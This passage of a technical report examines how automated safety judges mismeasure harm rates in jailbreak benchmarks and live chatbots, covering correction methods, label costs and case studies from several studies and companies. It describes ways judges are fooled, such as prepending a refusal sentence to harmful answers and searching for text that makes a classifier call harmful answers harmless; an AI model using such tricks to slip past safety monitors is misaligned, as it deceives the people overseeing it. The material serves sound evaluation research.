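This check can need few labels even for fairly rare harms, because the two assumptions predict different precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In the first table of this section, a flagged share of 2.78% meant a harm rate of 2.00% under label shift and 1.42% with a stable curve. Precision should rise to 65% under label shift but stay at 48% with a stable curve. If people label 200 randomly chosen flagged answers, the result will usually be within seven points of the true share, which is enough to tell 65% from 48%. If only 30% turn out to be harmful, both assumptions are wrong.

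The new labels also make the choice of assumption less important. If 65% of the flagged answers are harmful, confirmed harm is 2.78% × 65%, or 1.8% of all answers. The analyst then needs an assumption only for the harm the judge missed. If r is still 90%, missed harm is 0.2% of all answers, for a total of 2.0%. If instead the share of unflagged answers that are harmful is still 0.10%, the total is 1.9%. With 200 labels, the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 0.6 percentage points to 0.1.

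## When the judge errs differently on different models and attacks

People mostly use safety statistics to compare models or attacks. If a judge had the same sensitivity r and false positive rate f on every answer, it would rank them correctly even when the measured harm rates were far too high. But r and f depend on how an answer is written, and different models and attacks produce different kinds of answers. The judge's errors can then create a false difference, or hide or reverse a real one.

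### How a comparison can reverse

Suppose a judge flags a share p_A of model A's answers and a share p_B of model B's. If r and f differ between the two models, then

p_A − p_B = J_A(θ_A − θ_B) + (r_A − r_B)θ_B + (f_A − f_B)(1 − θ_B)

The first term is the true difference, shrunk by Youden's J. The other two terms come from the judge's errors. When harm is rare, θ_B is close to zero, so a difference in sensitivity hardly matters, but nearly all of the difference in false positive rates is added to the measured difference.

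| | True harm rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 90% | 1.2% | 1.29% |
| Model B | 0.2% | 90% | 1.0% | 1.18% |

Model A is half as harmful as model B but looks slightly worse, because the judge wrongly flags two more of every 1,000 harmless answers from model A than from model B. Judging more answers would narrow the confidence intervals but leave the models in the wrong order.

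For common harms, differences in sensitivity matter too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the judge must measure each of them accurately. They illustrate the second condition with two systems that both give harmful answers to exactly half of the attacks. The judge has an r of 76% and an f of 16% on the first system, and an r of 90% and an f of 30% on the second, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. The first system's reported rate wouldn't reach 60% until it gave harmful answers to about 73% of attacks. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each system wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both.

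Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed a set of attacks in 2024, noticed that both of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm. They rarely saw such false positives on other models.

### Reusing one model's correction for another

The Rogan–Gladen correction, (p − f) / (r − f), removes the judge's errors if r and f are right for the model in question. Measuring them takes human labels, so a company might label one model's answers and reuse the result for the next model. When both models get the same r and f, f cancels out of the difference:

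corrected difference = (p_A − p_B) / J

If the judge does better than chance, J is positive, so applying the same correction to both rates enlarges the measured difference but can't change its sign. If the raw rates are in the wrong order, the corrected rates will be too, with a larger gap between them.

Fiedler showed this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two larger models judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer. Here, a positive item is a correct answer rather than a harmful one. The table shows how much more accurate Gemma appeared than Qwen on biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

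| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Qwen's correction for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Separate PPI++ corrections | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma was the more accurate model, but the shared correction estimated that it was far less accurate, and the intervals for the difference excluded zero. PPI++ with labels from each model correctly ranked Gemma higher but overstated the gap. It used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, divided between the two models.

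Fiedler also derived the error in a single model's corrected rate. In this report's notation, if the analyst applies model B's correction to model A, then

bias = [(r_A − r_B)θ_A + (f_A − f_B)(1 − θ_A)] / J_B

The bias therefore grows as 1/J_B. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it accepted 60.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65.2% of Gemma's. So its J on Qwen's answers was 0.38. With Gemma's true accuracy of 76.6%, the formula gives a bias of −46 points. The corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 24.4%, 52 points too low. Chance errors in the labelled sample account for the rest of the gap.

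When harm is rare, a shared correction can fail even if J is high. In the opening example, J is 0.89 for model B, so dividing by it changes little. But the 0.2-point difference in f alone shifts model A's corrected rate by 0.22 points, more than twice its true harm rate.

### Checking whether two models can share a correction

Fiedler proposes a check called ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on one model's answers and its J on the other's. The analyst labels a sample from each model and calculates ΔJ with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the analyst shouldn't use a shared correction for the two models. On biology, ΔJ was −0.29 for one judge and −0.35 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero, so the check would have detected the reversal. But the check requires labels from both models, so a shared correction saves much less labeling than it was supposed to.

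Fiedler treats a ΔJ interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient to justify the shared correction. On mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the ΔJ intervals for both judges included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

One reason is that ΔJ can't detect changes in r and f that offset each other. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.60 for both systems, so ΔJ is zero, yet their reported rates differ by 14 points. The changes partly offset each other in Fiedler's engineering questions too. Mistral Large accepted clearly more of Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's (36% against 20%), but it also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct answers, so ΔJ was −0.10, with an interval that included zero. The shared correction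 put Gemma 20.8 points ahead, when the true lead was 1.2 points. Comparing r and f separately would have revealed the difference in the judge's errors.

ΔJ is almost useless for rare harms. In the opening example it is only −0.002, yet the order of the models reverses. An analyst would have to compare the false positive rates directly, and measuring their difference to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 21,000 labelled harmless answers from each model.

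### Writing style

A model's style can change r and f without changing how harmful its answers are. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as a list, a news report and a story, and people then labeled the new versions without seeing the old labels. The new labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of answers in every style.

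Stories changed the judges' errors considerably, while lists and news reports mostly had small effects. The judges were three guards and the HarmBench classifier, a language model that the makers of the HarmBench test set trained to recognise successful attacks. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error rates, with a true harm rate of 50%.

| Judge | Harm missed, original → story | False positive rate, original → story | Flagged share, original | Flagged share, story |
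|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% | 58% |

The HarmBench classifier would make a model that tended to answer in stories look 16 points safer than an equally harmful model, while Llama Guard would make it look 4 points more harmful. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, a single answer changes an error rate by two points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

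Apologies have a similar effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 language models decide which of two answers was safer. In one test, the answers were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, although it could have declared a tie. Most other judges also preferred it, but Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

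That test exaggerates the problem, because the judge had no other basis for choosing. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added an apology to all of one model's answers, its win rate changed by at most 15 points, which is still enough to reverse a close comparison. The order in which the judge read the two answers shifted win rates even more, by up to 29 points, though this can't happen when a judge reads one answer at a time. The judges agreed with human raters on 62% to 71% of the pairs, and those with higher agreement weren't reliably less sensitive to such features. If the safe answers in a test set usually contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by recognising apologies.

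Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found the same weakness in judges that read single answers. Gao took harmful answers that a judge had correctly flagged and added one sentence of refusal to the start of each. Three general-purpose language models then failed to flag between 39% and 88% of them, while the HarmBench classifier missed 0.4%. Two people reread 80 of the answers whose verdicts had changed after this or similar additions. They initially disagreed on five, in two cases because the refusal had misled one of them, but concluded that all 80 were still harmful. A model that often expresses reluctance before complying could therefore look much safer than one that complies just as often without comment.

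The HarmBench classifier resisted these additions. But Gao used the classifier's published weights to search for text that would make it label harmful answers as harmless, and succeeded in 21 of 30 cases.

### The same answers, different judges

Gao also compared the four judges on 596 human-labelled answers from the set used to validate HarmBench's classifier. About 45% of the answers were harmful. The flagged shares below are calculated from Gao's figures for precision and sensitivity (which Gao calls recall).

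| Judge | Sensitivity | Precision | Flagged share | Flagged share × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% | 3% |

The measured rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. An attack would look harmless in a paper that scored it with Qwen2.5-3B compared with a paper that scored the same attack with the HarmBench classifier. The general-purpose judges were small models, and Gao hadn't tuned their prompts, so stronger judges would probably differ less.

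Security tools have the same problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a program that sends a model many kinds of attack and reports how often each one works. Most of Garak's built-in judges look for particular words or patterns. The researchers used Grok 4.1 to rejudge about 23,000 answers from three models. Grok and Garak's judge disagreed on more than 5% of the answers for 22 of 25 kinds of attack, and on more than half for six kinds. Reported success rates varied by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. The researchers put the original judges' accuracy at 72% and their replacement method's at 89%, but they calculated both figures from GPT-5.2's verdicts, so the figures mainly measure agreement with that model.

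Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues for one attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Scaling by precision

Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. The product is the confirmed harm discussed earlier:

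flagged share × precision = rθ

Scaling removes the false flags but doesn't add back the harm the judge missed. It lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true rate, because that classifier misses very little. For Phi-3.5-mini, it makes the estimate worse, lowering it from 36% to 29% when the true rate is 45%. Gao notes that the method doesn't fix low sensitivity.

Scaling restores the right order between two groups as long as r is similar in both, however much f differs. In the opening example, people labeling 500 flagged answers from each model would find about 7% of model A's and 15% of model B's to be harmful, which gives confirmed harm of 0.09% and 0.18%. The difference of 0.09 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 points, so 1,000 labels are enough to show that model B is worse. Comparing the false positive rates directly would have taken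 more than 40,000 labels.

If r differs, scaling alone can produce the wrong order. Suppose one attack truly succeeds 40% of the time and another 50%, but the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers from the first and only 60% from the second. After scaling, their rates are 36% and 30%. Differences in r this large are plausible, given how a change of style affected the HarmBench classifier.

### Judging answers to attacks

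The largest set of human labels on this question comes from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They tried to get four open-weight models to comply with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, using five methods that ranged from repeating the plain request to automated searches for more effective wording. People then labelled 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT, a judge model that scores answers from 0 to 1, had scored above 0.5. The labels ran from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful.

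The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, balanced so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Random guessing would be right half of the time, and three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of the answers. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of the larger Gemma 3 27B's. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. The AUC of one judge, JailJudge, on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

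These figures come from a selected set of answers, so they don't show that judges are right only half of the time on all answers to attacks. The study left out refusals, which make up most answers and which judges usually recognise. Its selection also made the other judges look worse wherever they shared errors with StrongREJECT. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers and share half of their false flags. The second judge is correct on 99% of all harmless answers, but on only 50% of those the first judge flagged.

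Gao's results fit this explanation. The same HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's 596 answers, which no other judge had screened in this way. The newer models and attacks in Schwinn and colleagues' study, or Gao's use of the classifier's own validation set, could also explain part of the gap.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many answers were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The counts are more likely to be right, because Schwinn and colleagues also state that higher levels of harm had fewer answers, in which case the three harmful levels can't contain more than 60% of the total. If the labelled answers are typical of those that StrongREJECT flagged, almost four in five of its flags were false. Unusually strict labelling doesn't explain this, because labellers were told to count partial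 compliance as harmful and to ignore whether an answer's instructions would work.

Schwinn and colleagues scaled each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw rate then had the lowest. That attack relies most on repetition, trying up to 10,000 variations of each request. This result is strong evidence that false flags can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is correct. People labelled only flagged answers, so nobody knows whether the judge, StrongREJECT, missed more harm from some attacks than from others.

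The other reason is that an attack counts as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the answers, whereas precision describes single answers. Suppose 20% of flagged answers are harmful. A request with one flagged answer then has a 20% chance of being a real success. If a request has five flagged answers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

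Multiplying the whole success rate by 20% would understate the success of an attack that produced several flagged answers per request. Answers to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the true chance that at least one is harmful lies between 20% and 67%. Schwinn and colleagues also calculate this kind of probability, and recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. More directly, people can read the flagged answers and count the requests with at least one harmful answer.

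### False alarms over repeated tries

Repetition produces false alarms even when the judge rarely errs. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in k tries is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The table applies this to a model that never gives a harmful answer. Each figure is the attack success rate the judge would report.

| Tries per request | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
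|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

If f is 1%, an attack that makes 100 tries per request would appear about six times as successful as one that makes 10, even if neither ever works. Some attacks also use a judge's scores to select the next try, so they can drift toward answers that the judge wrongly flags. False alarms may then accumulate faster than the formula predicts.

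False flags accumulate more slowly over repeated tries if they cluster on certain requests. Suppose the average false-flag rate f is still 1%, but all the false flags come from a tenth of the requests, where the judge flags 10% of harmless answers. After 100 tries, practically all of those requests will have at least one false flag and the others will have none, so the reported success rate is 10%, compared with 63% if the false flags were spread evenly.

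Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should try each request more times, because real users send models so many requests that even rare failures will happen. They used 100 HarmBench requests and counted an attack as successful if StrongREJECT scored any answer above 0.5. With one try per request after an automated search for effective wording, the success rate was 20% for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 tries, the order reversed, with 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

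Beyer and colleagues had people label part of their data to examine the effect of false positives. Their published rates also limit how common evenly spread false positives can have been. When they sent Llama each plain request 1,000 times, the judge flagged at least one answer for 65% of the requests. If f had been 1% for every request, the judge would have flagged at least one answer for practically all of them. An evenly spread f can therefore have been at most about 0.1%, which would add a false success on no more than 5% of requests over 50 tries. Such false positives can't explain most of the rise from 37% to 79%, but they could account for much of the eight-point gap between Gemma and Llama.

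This limit doesn't apply when false flags are clustered, and the work of Schwinn and colleagues suggests that clustering matters. The two studies had several researchers, the judge and two models in common, yet most of the flagged answers that people read turned out to be harmless. Both findings can be true if the judge's false flags fall mainly on particular requests, such as those that a model tends to answer at length and in a compliant tone but without harmful content.

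Real successes accumulate with repetition too, so success rates based on different numbers of tries aren't comparable even with a perfect judge. Comparing them breaks the first condition set by Chouldechova and colleagues. They describe a well-known 2023 paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack, with 392 tries per request, and 31% for an older attack, with one try. If each try had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time.

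Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, without any attack. Their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The original study, which used a different judge, had reported a rate of at most 88% for any attack on that model. Some of the requests were barely harmful. The researchers thought a model would clearly violate OpenAI's policy by complying with only one of the ten requests about political activities.

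### When rankings survive a change of judge

Unequal errors matter less when the true differences are large. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 879 harmful requests, most of them in Bengali. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rated 53.6% of the 15,822 answers at least partly harmful, and they report that a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced their findings. The models' rates ranged from 17.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89.5% for Mistral Medium 3. A judge's error rates would have to differ by tens of percentage points between those two models to reverse their order, but a much smaller difference could easily reverse the order of models a few points apart.

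Other judges gave very different totals for the same answers. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 15.4%, and its agreement with Claude was no better than chance (kappa 0.014). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard agreed with Claude much more closely (kappa 0.667). Islam and colleagues attribute the gap to the judges' different thresholds for harm, since Llama Guard's total is close to the 14.7% of answers that Claude rated fully harmful.

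Even with a single judge, the threshold for counting an answer as harmful can reverse a comparison. With partly harmful answers included, the rate of harmful answers was 50.4% for direct requests in English and 63.3% for requests in formal, newspaper-style Bengali. With only fully harmful answers included, it was 18.7% for English and 13.5% for formal Bengali. Models answering the formal requests often wrote mock newspaper articles that included some harmful details but no complete instructions.

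Claude's verdicts agree moderately with human labels. On 300 answers, its kappa was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.56 with another, while the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.59. But the answers covered five kinds of request, and about 60 for each, if evenly split, is too few to rule out a ten-point difference in the judge's false positive rate between formal and casual Bengali. Such a difference could account for part of the study's main finding, a 17-point gap between those two styles.

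Agreement from a second judge doesn't prove that a comparison between models is correct, because both judges could make the same unequal errors. Suppose 0.1% of each model's answers are harmful, and two judges each wrongly flag 5% of the first model's harmless answers and 1% of the second's. Both judges will rate the first model as about five times as harmful as the second. A high correlation between two judges' rates is even weaker evidence, because a judge that doubled every rate would correlate perfectly with one that was exactly right.

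Judges share errors of this kind. Schwinn and colleagues tested each of their four judges on the answers that the other three had got wrong. Three of the judges were right on only 17% to 30% of these answers, compared with 51% to 59% of answers overall. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. Using a panel helps only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges biased in different directions and took the majority verdict. This panel was less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it.

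Human labels can test a ranking of models if they cover outputs from every model in it. Models with similar rates need the most labels, because a small difference between the judge's errors on one model and on another can reverse their order.

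## How harm rates from live systems are measured

Companies can test a judge against human labels only if people are allowed to read the items it judged, which on live systems are often private conversations. Companies differ in how well they check their judges and in whether they correct their published harm rates for the judges' errors.

### Rates for users and rates for messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains estimates of how often people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT.

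| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% of them is over 560,000 people. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

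OpenAI doesn't give the judge's sensitivity, false positive rate or precision, and reports no correction. It warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. In a footnote, it explains that a judge has to raise some false flags to catch a useful share of these conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If that were also true of the judge for psychosis and mania, fewer than half of the users it flagged would have shown such signs.

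False flags can distort the share of users more than the share of messages. Suppose each user sends 20 messages a week, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. These false flags would make up only a tenth of the published message rate of 0.01%. But if one flagged message is enough to count a user, they would add about 0.02% of users (20 × 0.001%), more than a quarter of the published 0.07%. Real signs of psychosis probably cluster in a few people's messages, while scattered false flags each add another person.

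Combining rates from different measurements is also risky. Williams and colleagues found that in March 2026, 5.2 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The earlier figure of 0.01% means that 10 of every 100,000 messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. The first rate is about half the second, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT answered about half of those messages harmfully, because the two measurements covered different models and months, and people can have delusional beliefs without psychosis or mania. To find out how often ChatGPT handles a crisis badly, researchers would have to label both the signs of crisis and the answers in the same sample.

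OpenAI's own tests of those answers used deliberately difficult conversations. In automated scoring of more than 1,000 of them, the new version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's mental health standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests "are not representative of average production traffic". The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, but they were judging ChatGPT's answers, not detecting users in crisis.

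### What fifty labelled conversations can show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. This includes three problems, which are conversations that could give users false beliefs, those in which users hand over moral judgments to Claude, and those in which they hand over personal decisions. The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Of the three problems, "reality distortion", such as confirming a delusion, was most often rated severe, at a rate of 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300.

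To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Claude's rating matched the label exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The conversations came from users who had sent feedback to Anthropic, and the researchers deliberately included many that seemed severe.

This check can't show whether 0.076% is roughly right. The rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening. If Claude had wrongly rated 1% of those conversations as severe, false flags alone could have produced the whole figure. Finding no false flags in 50 harmless conversations wouldn't rule out a false positive rate of 6%.

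The 96% figure also leaves out the errors that matter most here, because a "severe" rating counts as close enough when the person chose "moderate". According to Anthropic's public summary of the study, about one conversation in 245 had moderate reality distortion, about five times as many as had the severe kind. If Claude rated one in ten of those moderate cases as severe, this would add about 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, more than half of its published value.

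The results include some false flags. One scale measured whether users treated Claude as an authority over them, but the second most common pattern among 539 flagged conversations was the reverse: users made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to the limits of their classifier.

They also looked for signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They adjusted this judge's prompt until its output matched their own view of a handful of real cases. They argue that its false positive rate must be low, since it would otherwise have flagged many more conversations. The rate can't be much above 0.048% for that reason, but a false positive rate of 0.048% would be enough to account for every flag.

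Missed cases could instead make the measured rates too low. In a separate test on 5,000 feedback conversations, the screening step removed 12% of those that Claude Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. If it removed the same share from the main sample, adding those conversations back would raise the combined rate by about 14%.

Sharma and colleagues report no correction for these errors, and their confidence intervals cover only sampling error. They warn that their results are not "high-precision estimates". Yet they multiply the 0.076% by 100 million daily conversations to estimate that a chatbot of that size would have 76,000 severe cases a day. Anthropic's public summary says that the researchers validated the classifiers against human labels, but leaves out the 74% and 96% figures.

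### Similar test scores and different rates

A larger validation set doesn't solve the problem if it differs from live traffic. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built four detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or discouraging human relationships. They tested the detectors on human-labelled answers, mostly to prompts designed to provoke these behaviours, and then ran them on 10,066 answers from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models.

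| Detector | F1 on labelled test set | Share of WildChat answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.74 | 3.2% |
| Small neural network | 0.71 | 3.8% |
| Language-model judge | 0.77 | 0.4% |
| Linear classifier, then judge | 0.79 | 1.5% |

The test scores are similar, but the highest WildChat rate is more than nine times the lowest. The paper may have swapped the last two rates, though this wouldn't change the range. The combined detector flags an answer only if both the classifier and the judge do, so it should rarely flag more than the judge alone. On another set of conversations, the combined detector flagged 14.9% of answers and the judge flagged 21.5%.

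Akpinar and colleagues don't present any of the four rates as the true one. On other datasets, people checked answers that the detectors had flagged, which estimates precision but not how much the detectors missed. The first two detectors had an expected calibration error below 0.05 on the test set, but an error of that size could be larger than the whole WildChat rate. Akpinar and colleagues also warn against assuming that calibration carries over to live traffic.

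### Six hundred conversations read by clinicians

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, collected human labels on data from the population they were measuring. They audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employed four of the six authors. They wanted to know how often users mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-injury without receiving crisis resources, such as a hotline number. Ash can offer these itself, and a separate safety classifier can display them in a banner.

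The researchers sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language-model judge read each conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations the judge flagged but the safety classifier missed, and confirmed that 80 were about suicide or self-injury. Ash had offered crisis resources in all but three of them.

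Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, dividing the three failures by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Most of those 800 did not depend on Ash alone. Dividing the same three failures by the 80 cases that did gives 3.8%, and dividing them by all 20,000 conversations gives 0.015%.

A change in the flagging threshold can also look like a trend. In September, the researchers counted a conversation as flagged if the judge flagged it in any of its four readings. In December they required at least three, because clinicians couldn't keep up with the false flags. The flagged share fell from 5.8% to 2.2%, but September's share would have been 2.6% under the December threshold.

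Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without knowing how the judge or the safety classifier had labeled them. They identified six as being about suicide or self-injury. At the December threshold, the judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594 conversations, a false positive rate of 0.84%. Its raw rate in this sample was 1.8%, almost twice the clinicians' 1.0%.

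These labels allow a rough correction of the judge's count. At the December threshold, the judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. Six of the 11 flags in the random sample were correct, so an estimated 2.4% × 6/11 = 1.3% of conversations were correctly flagged. With only 11 flags, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.6% to 2.0%, and it does not account for cases the judge missed. Stamatis and colleagues used the random sample mainly to bound the failure rate and did not calculate the 1.3% figure.

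Ash offered crisis resources in all six cases that involved suicide or self-injury, which made up about 1% of the 600 conversations. By the rule of three, zero failures in 600 conversations puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at 0.5% of all conversations. Among users who needed help, the upper 95% limit is 39%, because there were only six cases.

The 0.5% limit also allows for up to 100 failures among the 20,000 conversations, far more than the three the audit found. A random sample of 600 had a 91% chance of including none of those three, so finding no failures in it is weak evidence about failures this rare. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not detect rare failures.

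They also divide the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%, to get a narrower estimate of three to 5.5 failures. This assumes the judge catches failures as easily as other cases. But if a user hints at suicide so indirectly that Ash misses it, the judge may miss it too, and the true number of failures could then be higher than 5.5.

### When Pinterest corrects its rates

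A platform that measures harm every day can check its judge continuously. Pinterest's system draws a daily sample of posts that people viewed and has a language model label them. In its usual settings, a post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times a risk score, s, from a separate model. Ignoring a tiny constant that gives every post some chance of selection, the estimate is

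estimated rate = (sum of 1/s over sampled posts labelled violating) / (sum of 1/s over all sampled posts)

Views don't appear in the formula because posts with more views are already more likely to be in the sample. The risk score only guides the sampling, and dividing by it removes its effect on the estimate. In three policy areas, using the score made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times higher.

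A false flag counts far more if the post has a low risk score. With a score of 0.5 it adds 2 to the upper sum, and with a score of 0.01 it adds 100. The relevant false positive rate is therefore the one weighted by views across the platform, which may differ from the rate on a convenient test set. Dobi and colleagues estimate it by sending a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers. Before launching a new metric, they also compare the judge's results with the majority vote of three people.

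Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate, f, reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, which means about a tenth of all flags are false. It also applies the correction when the gap between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. When f is far below the measured rate, Dobi and colleagues prefer to monitor f rather than correct for it, because they want to keep the main metric simple and, they note, estimating a small f takes many labelled harmless posts.

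This is reasonable if f is that small, but for a rare harm, confirming that f is that small also requires tens of thousands of labelled harmless posts.

Pinterest keeps its harm rates and error rates confidential, but its published comparisons with human reviewers imply minimum values for some error rates. In one policy area, a majority vote of three people had a false positive rate 1.3 points below that of a single reviewer, so the single reviewer's rate must have been at least 1.3%. A majority vote of three language models was 0.6 points above the single reviewer, so its rate was at least 1.9%. If the models had a false positive rate of 1.9% on live traffic, Pinterest's rule would require a correction for any measured harm rate below 19%. These figures come from a test set, before experts had reviewed the prompt. False flags are probably much rarer on ordinary posts, but outsiders can't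 check how much rarer.

The choice of judge also affects how much harm the system misses. In the other policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity (the share of violations it caught) was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. Switching from Gemini to Claude would therefore lower sensitivity by 18 points, and the measured harm rate could fall even if users saw just as much harmful content. To avoid such shifts, Pinterest fixes the model version where it can and repeats its quality tests when the model changes.

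### Sudden rises

Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area in the configurations it describes. This is enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average rate, and larger changes trigger an alert.

Small changes in the judge can cause such an alert. If the measured rate is 0.1%, an increase in f from 0.002% to 0.008% raises that rate by 6%. But f would still be below a tenth of the measured rate, so that part of the rule wouldn't trigger a correction.

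Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden rises in the estimated harm rate as suspect. They have the language model judge label the same posts again, and experts review the flagged posts that affect the estimate most. The expert review is essential because a judge that misreads a policy will probably make the same error the second time. If the experts find that the judge caused the rise, the team re-estimates the judge's error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

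Experts usually find that the false flags are borderline posts, not obviously harmless ones. Dobi and colleagues argue that a rate inflated by such posts still reflects a worse experience for users, but they count these flags as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

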